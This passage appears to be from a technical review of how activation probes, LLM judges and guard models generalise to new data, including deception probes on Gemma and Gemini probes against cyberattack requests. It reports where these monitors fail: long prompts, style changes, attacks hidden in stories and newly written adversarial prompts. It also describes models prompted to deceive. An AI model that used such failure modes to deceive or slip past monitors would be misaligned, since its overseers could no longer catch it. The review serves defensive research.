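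To measure how well probes transfer, researchers train one probe on each dataset and test it on all of them. The scores form a square table called a *transfer matrix*. The diagonal cells show in-distribution performance, and the other cells show transfer from one dataset to another. An AUROC far below 0.5 in one of those other cells means that the probe's scores do predict the second dataset's labels, but in the wrong direction. A transfer matrix doesn't show whether training on several datasets at once would help. To test that, researchers need to train a probe on a mixture of datasets and test it on one left out of the mixture.

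### Truthfulness on 41 datasets and on seven

Liu and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale. They first trained probes for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone, as earlier studies had done, and tested them on eight datasets of factual questions, summaries and sentence completions. They then trained probes on 41 datasets that covered 14 kinds of task and included none of the eight test datasets. For comparison, they asked the model directly whether each answer was correct, and fine-tuned the whole model on the probes' training data. The last column below gives the accuracy when the training data also included examples from the eight test datasets.

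| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to the eight | 41 datasets to the eight | All 49 datasets to the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean probe | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Asking the model | 63.0% | 63.3% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning the model | 79.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% | 85.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the TruthfulQA probes had learned almost nothing that applied elsewhere, and asking the model directly worked better. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on the eight test datasets by 15 points for the logistic probe and 20 for the mass-mean probe. The logistic probe still scored 10 points lower than when its training included examples from the test datasets. The mass-mean probe had almost no such gap, but mainly because training on those examples hardly improved its accuracy.

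The amount of training data mattered much less than the number of datasets it came from. With ten training examples from each dataset, or 410 in total, the probes did about as well as with 800 from each. Most studies of LLM judges don't compare the effects of amount and variety in this way. The probes needed more labelled data than those 410 examples, because Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per dataset to decide which parts of the network to read. They didn't remove the training tasks most similar to the test tasks to check whether overlap affected the results.

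The mass-mean probe's advantage over asking the model also varies by model. On Mistral-7b, the probe scored 77.1% and asking scored 59.1%. On LLaMA2-13b-chat, the probe scored 73.9% and asking scored 72.7%.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, used an LLM judge to mark the answers, and trained a logistic probe on each dataset to predict which answers were correct. The probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), but probes trained on biology questions or mathematics problems mostly failed outside their own subjects. They found similar results with two other language models.

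They then trained a probe on six of the seven datasets and tested it on the one left out. Whichever dataset they left out, the probe did substantially worse on it than a probe trained on that dataset. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks made no difference, so the probe's simplicity doesn't seem to be the problem.

Adjusting the threshold can make such a probe accept fewer wrong answers, but it can also make the probe accept fewer correct ones. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar dataset. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, and the rate varied widely between datasets. A calibration method designed for multiple tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the share of correct answers that the probes accepted fell from 52% to 24%.

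### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies' measurements conflict less than their titles do. In both, a probe trained on other tasks does worse than one whose training included the target task. Transfer looks good in Liu and colleagues' study, which compares the probe with guessing and with asking the model, and bad in Azizian and colleagues' study, which compares it with a probe trained on the target dataset. The second comparison is demanding because a probe trained on the target dataset can also use that dataset's shortcuts, so some of the gap may be accuracy that a developer shouldn't want.

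Azizian and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the weights of different probes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was mostly below 0.5, and more similar probes transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). When they forced the probes to use few features, most pairs shared less than 15% of them. They conclude that the model has many separate "geometries of truth".

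But probes can be nearly orthogonal even if they share a common direction. Suppose the mass-mean direction for each dataset is the sum of a shared truth direction of length 1 and a quirk of length 3, and that the quirks are at right angles to one another and to the truth direction. Any two single-dataset probes then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Training on $T$ balanced datasets of equal size averages their directions, which preserves the shared part and shrinks the quirks to a length of $3/\sqrt{T}$. The cosine similarity between the resulting probe and the truth direction is

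$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/T}}$$

This is 0.32 for one dataset, 0.63 for six and 0.91 for 41. The lengths are invented, but the calculation shows that six datasets could be too few when 41 would be enough. The small overlap in features isn't decisive either, because the penalty that Azizian and colleagues used to limit the number of features tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Two probes can therefore track the same property through different features.

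Averaging across datasets removes quirks that differ between them, but not a shortcut that many of them share. Liu and colleagues' data may contain such a shortcut. When a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write convincing ones, so a probe could get part of its accuracy by recognising GPT-4's style. After training on examples from the two summary datasets, the fine-tuned model scored 96.2% and 99.4% on them, which suggests that something made the false summaries easy to recognise.

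The source of the answers may also explain part of the disagreement. A model may well have learned enough to recognize a false answer written by someone else. When it gives a wrong answer of its own, it often lacks the information to answer correctly, so a probe has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could plausibly differ between arithmetic and biology. If this explanation is right, the probes in the two studies detect different things. Training probes on dozens of datasets of the model's own answers would show whether variety helps in this harder case. Until someone tests this, Azizian and colleagues' result is more relevant to a developer who wants to catch a chatbot's own mistakes.

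### Deception on Gemma 3

Deception probes are instead meant to detect when a model has the correct information but outputs something else. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained logistic probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The paper is a single-author preprint covering one model family. Kumar used system prompts to induce the deception, so the results may not apply to models that deceive without being instructed to.

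Kumar used three datasets. In the first, the system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second has the model play characters who must deceive. In the third, taken from a benchmark called MASK, the model's statement contradicts what it appears to believe. This is the transfer matrix for the largest model, in AUROC:

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
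|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

All three probes would look perfect if tested only in-distribution. Yet the probe trained on false answers scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, meaning it ranked a random honest response above a random deceptive one 85% of the time. Some feature therefore helps separate honest from deceptive responses in both datasets, but it indicates deception in one and honesty in the other. The role-play probe transferred better in the smaller 4B model, scoring 0.874 on false answers and 0.854 on contradicted beliefs.

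Kumar checked whether the probes failed because each one used the layer that was best for its own training data. Retraining them at the best layer for the test data didn't help on average. These averages are hard to interpret because the check lists a mean of 0.602 for the original probes on the other datasets at 27B, but the six values in the matrix average 0.418.

The probes were also sensitive to writing style. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, and sarcastic, and tested the false-answer probe on those answers. Its mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and 0.485 for the 27B model. When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the new probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

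Varied training data deserves only part of the credit for this recovery. The new 27B probe read layer 34 of the network, whereas the one that failed had read layer 27. On the four unseen styles, the averages for the 27B model were:

| 27B probe | AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Plain training data, layer 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Four styles added, layer 34 | 0.983 |

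At the same layer, training on more varied styles improved the result by 0.062. The rest of the improvement came from the change of layer or some other difference between the two experiments. If Kumar used the styled examples to choose the new layer, variety helped there too, but a developer could get most of the benefit from a small validation set in several styles, without adding styled examples to the training data. Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data entirely explains the 27B model's extra fragility is therefore too strong.

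It is also unclear whether the new probes transfer any better between kinds of deception, because Kumar tested them only on the false-answer task in different styles. They probably detect that the model is *under instructions* to deceive, as Kumar acknowledges. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model gave the right answer despite its instructions, and the probes detected these cases just as well as successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Training on several styles could therefore make a probe better at recognising those instructions without making it better at detecting deception that arises in another way.

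Kumar also claims to have ruled out that the model represents deception along a single direction, because a probe limited to the direction in which activations vary most scored between 0.61 and 0.80. But every linear probe scores activations along a single direction, and Kumar's ordinary probes scored 0.998 or more. The direction of greatest variation is not the one that best separates honest from deceptive responses. The failures in the transfer matrix are better evidence against a universal direction, although the shared-direction calculation above applies to them too.

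### One deception probe or several

If a probe learns to recognise one kind of instruction, changing the instruction should change what it detects. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) test this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They give the model two copies of the start of a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as if the model had written it. The system prompt describes an honest speaker in one copy and a deceptive speaker in the other. They then train a logistic probe to tell the copies apart. Because the response has the same words in both, the probe has to use the effect of the system prompt.

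The researchers trained 2,000 such probes with different system prompts, statements, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of statements explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. More varied facts would evidently have made little difference, since a probe trained on statements about whales can perform about as well as one trained on statements about history.

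They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The probe from the standard prompt had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they selected using 150 examples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

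Part of the larger gain comes from choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores. To estimate how much, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is real. They also generated a test set for each kind of deception and knew in advance which probe matched each set. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 sets but ranked among the top three probes on only eight.

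Choosing the right prompt helps most where the standard prompt fails. On one part of MASK, in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. But probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, and a well-chosen prompt closes only about a third of the average gap between the standard prompt and those probes.

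The "universal" probe in this study is not comparable to Liu and colleagues' probe, because it learned from a single pair of prompts and the researchers chose it for doing well on average. Neither Kumar nor Natarajan and colleagues report training one probe on many kinds of deception and testing it on a kind left out of training. That experiment would show whether varied training data helps here as it did for truthfulness, and it would take little work because the 16 pairs of prompts are already written.

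### Short prompts and very long ones

The best evidence from a deployed system comes from Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of these probes on short prompts, and the simplest probe missed almost every such request in long prompts. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code.

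That probe fails because it averages its scores over all tokens. If each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, a 100-token request averages 5 on its own. When the same request is placed in 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

An *attention probe* replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and it learns which tokens deserve more weight. For one attention head, the score is

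$$\frac{\sum_j e^{\,q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q^\top y_j}}$$

where $y_j$ is a transformed version of the activations at token $j$, $q$ determines how much weight a token gets, and $v$ determines its score. This helps, but not enough. If $q^\top y_j$ is 4 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token gets 55 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 1,000-token prompt, 100 harmful tokens then have 86% of the total weight. In a prompt with 900,000 tokens, they have 0.6%.

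Kramár and colleagues' first remedy, *MultiMax*, uses only the highest-scoring token for each head, so harmless text can't dilute the score. But a long prompt has many more chances to produce one misleading token. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, a harmless 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. As a compromise, their second design takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

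The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed and its false alarm rate on long, ordinary coding prompts. The last column is a weighted error over all nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks in conversations missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
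| Average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

A MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The window design avoided both extremes without any long prompts in its training data. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best one had a weighted error of 2.5% and also used a form of maximum. The best probes beat the older designs by more than the margin of error, though the differences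 among the best probes are within it.

A probe's design affected its test error far more than its random starting weights did. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different starting weights. Choosing the run with the lowest validation error instead of a typical run lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the difference between the best and the simplest design was 3.9 points.

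They conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. For prompt length, however, their results suggest that either is enough. Training on long prompts cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, while the window design missed 3.0% without such training. The practical difference is that training on long prompts takes a lot of compute. The evidence for needing both comes from the other shifts and is less direct, because the main comparison varies the architecture but doesn't test the effect of removing conversations or legitimate security questions from the training data.

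The results on conversations show most clearly that a better design isn't sufficient. Although the probes' training data included conversational attacks, the window design missed about a quarter of them in the test, three times its miss rate on short attacks. One possible reason is that the researchers set the thresholds using only short prompts. On attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, none of which were in the training data, the window design missed 2.4%, compared with 70.5% for the simple average. But it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had written into a story, and Kramár and colleagues don't claim any real protection against attackers who adapt to the probe.

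The window design also solves a known problem, since the researchers built it after seeing probes fail on long prompts. It is useful, but it resembles the methods for removing named shortcuts from reward models, which also target problems identified in advance. Its success on long prompts gives little reason to expect success on a shift that nobody has identified.

### Very few positive examples

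All these probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of positive examples, but a developer who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have only five. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether it is better to balance those five with five negative examples or to use all the ordinary data the developer has. They tested several kinds of probe on spam emails and on the MASK honesty benchmark.

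Across the five best probes, using all the negatives with one to ten positive examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 for honesty (340 negatives). The share of positives caught at a false positive rate of 1% rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC disappeared for spam and was only 0.007 for honesty.

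These gains are on new examples from the same source. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, they lowered both measures. A plausible reason is that 1,750 ordinary emails mostly help a probe recognize ordinary emails from that source, which is of little use on text messages.

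Having a language model write more positive examples also helped, up to a point. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC on the spam emails by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty made most probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also nearly identical. A language model may also struggle to write varied examples of misbehaviour that is far less familiar than spam.

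## Do test scores predict accuracy on new topics and newer models' outputs?

Suppose the developer has two judges. On new medical questions from the same source as the training data, judge A scores 90% and judge B scores 85%. She wants to use one of them on questions about tenancy law, or on answers from next year's chatbot, but has no labels for either. She wants to know how far a judge's accuracy will fall and whether A will still beat B. Test scores can be useless for predicting the fall but still help her choose the better judge. If both judges lose 20 points, A is still the better choice, even though its accuracy is 70% rather than 90%. If A falls to 70% and B only to 80%, relying on the test scores would lead her to overestimate the accuracy she would get and choose the worse judge.

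### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that test scores predict accuracy on new kinds of input comes from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They compared each model's accuracy on images from the training source with its accuracy on shifted images, such as satellite photographs from later years. Nearly all the models were less accurate on the shifted images, but for most shifts, accuracy on the shifted images was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original source.

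The line is straight only after a *probit transform*, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points with spread $\sigma$, centred at $\mu$ or $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has the accuracy

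$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\,\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and adds a displacement of length $\beta$ in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to $\theta$, so the displacement has almost no effect on the classifier. What remains is

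$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})$$

In one simulation, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1. A classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to 81.5% accuracy. A classifier that starts at 95% ends at 87.5%, and one that starts at 60% ends at 57%. The classifiers stay in the same order, but the number of percentage points each one loses depends on its starting accuracy.

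The line often fit the results on real images very closely. It accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the transformed accuracies of 1,060 classifiers tested on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 98.4% for the satellite photographs. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training moved a classifier along the same line.

If the same held for judges, the developer could choose A over B without any labels from tenancy law. To predict the drop, she would also need the slope, and estimating that would require testing several judges on labelled legal questions. She could then test A and B on those questions too.

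### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was a task of detecting tumours in tissue images, where the test images came from a hospital not included in training. Classifiers that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on the new one. Another exception was CIFAR-10 images with random noise added. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation there, though this rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

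Models pretrained on a larger image collection and then fine-tuned stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite photographs, but followed a different line for photographs of wild animals. When two classifiers are on different lines, the one with the higher test score can be less accurate after a shift, so a developer can't rely on test scores to rank classifiers that learned from different data.

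The derivation also assumes that the displacement of the inputs is unrelated to the classifier, which is doubtful when the classifier relies on a shortcut. If long answers were usually better in the training data and are usually worse in the new data, the shift moves the inputs along a direction that the classifier has learned to weight. A classifier that relies more on length will then do better before the shift and worse after it.

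Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, show that this can happen on real data. They took ten networks for the tissue images and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose slightly and accuracy on the new hospital usually fell. They then trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features, which produced classifiers with a much wider range of accuracies. As accuracy on the familiar hospitals increased across these classifiers, accuracy on the new hospital rose, peaked and then declined.

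Teney and colleagues think that earlier studies missed the decline because of how they sampled models. When they kept only the classifiers with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the decline disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because accuracy on familiar data was nearly equal, while accuracy on the new hospital varied widely. The common practice of discarding every candidate without a top test score has a similar effect, since it removes the classifiers that could have revealed a trade-off.

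They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, using ordinary training methods. They also cite published results on three language-inference benchmarks where the shift was severe. They acknowledge that how often this happens is unknown, and the clearest pattern in the tissue data came from classifiers they had deliberately made unusual. But the results from ordinary classifiers still show that stopping training at the best test score can mean stopping too late for the best accuracy on new data.

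Label noise may make test scores even less reliable as predictors. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy after a shift negative, and that shortcuts can have the same effect. A plausible explanation is that a model fits mislabelled examples by putting small weights on many irrelevant features, and that these weights do little harm until the shift changes those features. Preference data seems to be at risk because annotators often disagree about which answer is better.

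### A hundred runs of the same model

Even classifiers that share an architecture and a training set can behave differently after the inputs shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the MNLI entailment data 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They tested every run on MNLI and on HANS, the test built to expose the word-overlap shortcut.

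| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all pairs where word overlap misleads and the reused words are not adjacent | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. But on the swapped sentences, one run was always wrong and another was right two times in three. The variation had limits, since no run learned to handle the passive sentences.

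The MNLI scores could hardly have identified the better runs. With 9,815 test examples, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and all 100 runs scored within 1.2 points of one another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a similar problem without any intended shift in the data. Among 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase task, the 15% with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Validation scores were more informative for the larger BERT because its runs differed more in their real accuracy.

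McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are equally good for MNLI, and that each run ends in one of them by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later analysis of the same 100 models that supports this idea, in which the runs that used syntax and the runs that matched words lay in separate low-loss regions. But each run made only three passes through the training data, and Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth. Longer training might have narrowed the differences between runs.

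The explanation applies to judges, reward models and guard models, since developers fine-tune a large network in each case. It doesn't apply to a logistic probe, whose loss has no separate minima. Old results on BERT can't establish how much modern judges vary between runs. A developer could measure this by fine-tuning her judge five times and testing all five copies on a small labelled sample from the new domain.

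### Judges and stronger models' answers

Singh and colleagues ran the most direct test for judges, varying the models that wrote the answers. Their questions, all with known answers, came from DeepScaleR, which contains 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which contains 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology. They sampled 20 responses per question from each of nine language models. The weak models, mostly older, solved 17 to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the strong models, mostly newer, solved 42 to 50%.

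Each judging task pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets contain the same questions, so the questions can't explain a difference in accuracy between the sets. Singh and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if it picked the right response both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

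They fine-tuned three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) with three methods. GPT-4o wrote explanations and verdicts for the training pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the GPT-4o outputs that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make those outputs more likely than the ones that reached the wrong verdict. The third method combines the two losses. They used 70,000 training examples for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

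If $J_{\text{weak}}$ is a judge trained on weak models' answers and $J_{\text{strong}}$ is one trained on strong models' answers, the two main measures are

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

where the subscript of Acc gives the source of the test answers. FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it moves to newer answers. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from training on newer answers instead. A third measure, BackCompatibility, is the same comparison between the two judges on the *older* answers. These are the results for DeepScaleR on questions absent from training, with the three measures calculated from the raw accuracies in the paper:

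| Base model and recipe | $J_{\text{weak}}$ on weak answers | $J_{\text{weak}}$ on strong answers | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
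| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | −1.5 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge did worse on stronger models' answers, and every judge would have gained from training on them. Each test set has about 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the smallest differences may be noise. The paper reports MMLU-Pro results only for the two Mistral base models. The changes there were smaller, with FutureProof ranging from −0.1 to −1.8 and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4.

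FutureProof partly measures how hard the answers are to judge. Before any fine-tuning, the three base models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong answers than on the weak ones, about the same as the average drop for the trained judges. Difficulty affects RefreshAdvantage less because it compares two judges on the same pairs. Much of the benefit it measures must come from matching the training answers to the test answers. Strong models' answers aren't simply better training material in general, since judges trained on them did slightly worse on the weak answers on average.

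The table also bears on the developer's two questions. One way to compare two orderings is the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $d$ is the difference between a judge's two ranks. It is 1 when the orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Arithmetic on the nine $J_{\text{weak}}$ judges gives 0.96 between accuracy on weak answers and accuracy on strong answers, although the judges based on Llama saw a slightly different mix of generators. The rank correlation between accuracy on weak answers and the size of the drop is −0.10. The score therefore ranked the judges well and was no guide to how much each would lose. With scores from 39% to 71%, ranking them was fairly easy, and the two best judges did swap places.

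The ranking is much less reliable when the candidates were trained on different data. Suppose the developer tests both $J_{\text{weak}}$ and $J_{\text{strong}}$ on the older answers, the only ones she has labelled. She would choose $J_{\text{weak}}$ in six of the nine rows, because BackCompatibility is negative, but $J_{\text{strong}}$ is better on the newer answers in all nine. The same problem arose with the pretrained image classifiers, which could follow a different line.

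### Updating a judge, and new questions

Training a new judge for every generation of chatbots is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried *continual training*. They took the DPO judges trained on weak models' DeepScaleR answers and trained them further, with one pass through the strong models' answers.

| Base model | $J_{\text{weak}}$ on strong answers | After continual training | $J_{\text{strong}}$ on strong answers |
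|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The extra pass gave the Llama judge about half of the available gain and the other two judges little or none. According to the paper's text, the advantage of training from scratch nearly disappears for both Mistral judges, but its raw accuracies show gaps of 4.3 and 3.7 points. FutureProof is misleading for Ministral-8B. It improved from −1.5 to −0.4 only because accuracy on weak answers fell from 56.4% to 55.3%, while accuracy on strong answers did not improve. A developer who tracks only the drop in accuracy from weak to strong answers could mistake a worse judge for a more robust one.

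The last experiment changed the questions and kept the same generators. Singh and colleagues compared accuracy on new answers to questions from the training set with accuracy on new answers to other questions from the same dataset. On DeepScaleR, the judges were less accurate on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop across all 18 was 4.9 points. Mistral-24B with the combined recipe had the largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1% on strong models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

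The base models without fine-tuning did about as well on the unseen questions as on the training questions, so the unseen ones were not noticeably harder. A likelier explanation for the judges' lower accuracy is that they had memorized the solutions to some training problems and could check new responses against them. A test set that reuses training questions can therefore overstate a judge's accuracy, even when every response is new. On DeepScaleR, moving to unseen questions had a larger average effect than moving to stronger models' answers.

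These unseen questions come from the same source, so the experiment doesn't test a real change of subject, such as training a judge on olympiad mathematics and testing it on tenancy law. The generators also differed only modestly in ability, since even the strong models solved no more than half of the mathematics problems.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

Guard models offer a less encouraging comparison. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study. The public prompts are not an in-distribution test in the strict sense, but developers often use such datasets to train or compare guard models. The paper gives both accuracies for nine models:

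| Guard model | Public prompts (rank) | New prompts (rank) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% (1st) | 33.8% (5th) | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% (2nd) | 41.5% (4th) | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% (3rd) | 46.9% (3rd) | 37.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% (4th) | 27.6% (7th) | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% (5th) | 24.1% (9th) | 40.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% (6th) | 51.0% (1st) | 9.9 |
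| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% (7th) | 29.7% (6th) | 27.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% (8th) | 49.7% (2nd) | 6.5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% (9th) | 24.8% (8th) | 26.2 |

The rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is 0.10 (calculated from the table; the paper does not report it). The model with the best public score came fifth on the new prompts, and the two best there ranked sixth and eighth by public score. With only nine models, though, the estimate is very uncertain, and a true correlation of 0.6 could easily produce a result this low. Each accuracy on the new prompts also has a margin of error of about eight points.

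Some of the gaps come from the different mix of prompts in each set. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard model that catches half of the harmful prompts and passes 95% of the harmless ones in both sets would score 67% on the public set and 53% on the new set. The mix could explain the whole gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B. If that model passed every harmless prompt, it caught about 21% of the harmful prompts in the public set and 19% in the new set.

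Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for this explanation. To score 91.0% on the public prompts, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones, even if it passed every harmless one. It can't have caught more than 36% of the harmful new prompts. One possible reason is *contamination*, meaning that its training data included the public prompts or close variants of them. Its public score would then partly reflect memory, like the judges' scores on questions they had already seen. Another possible reason is that the new prompts are harder. Young wrote them to test particular weaknesses, and notes that the results can't prove contamination.

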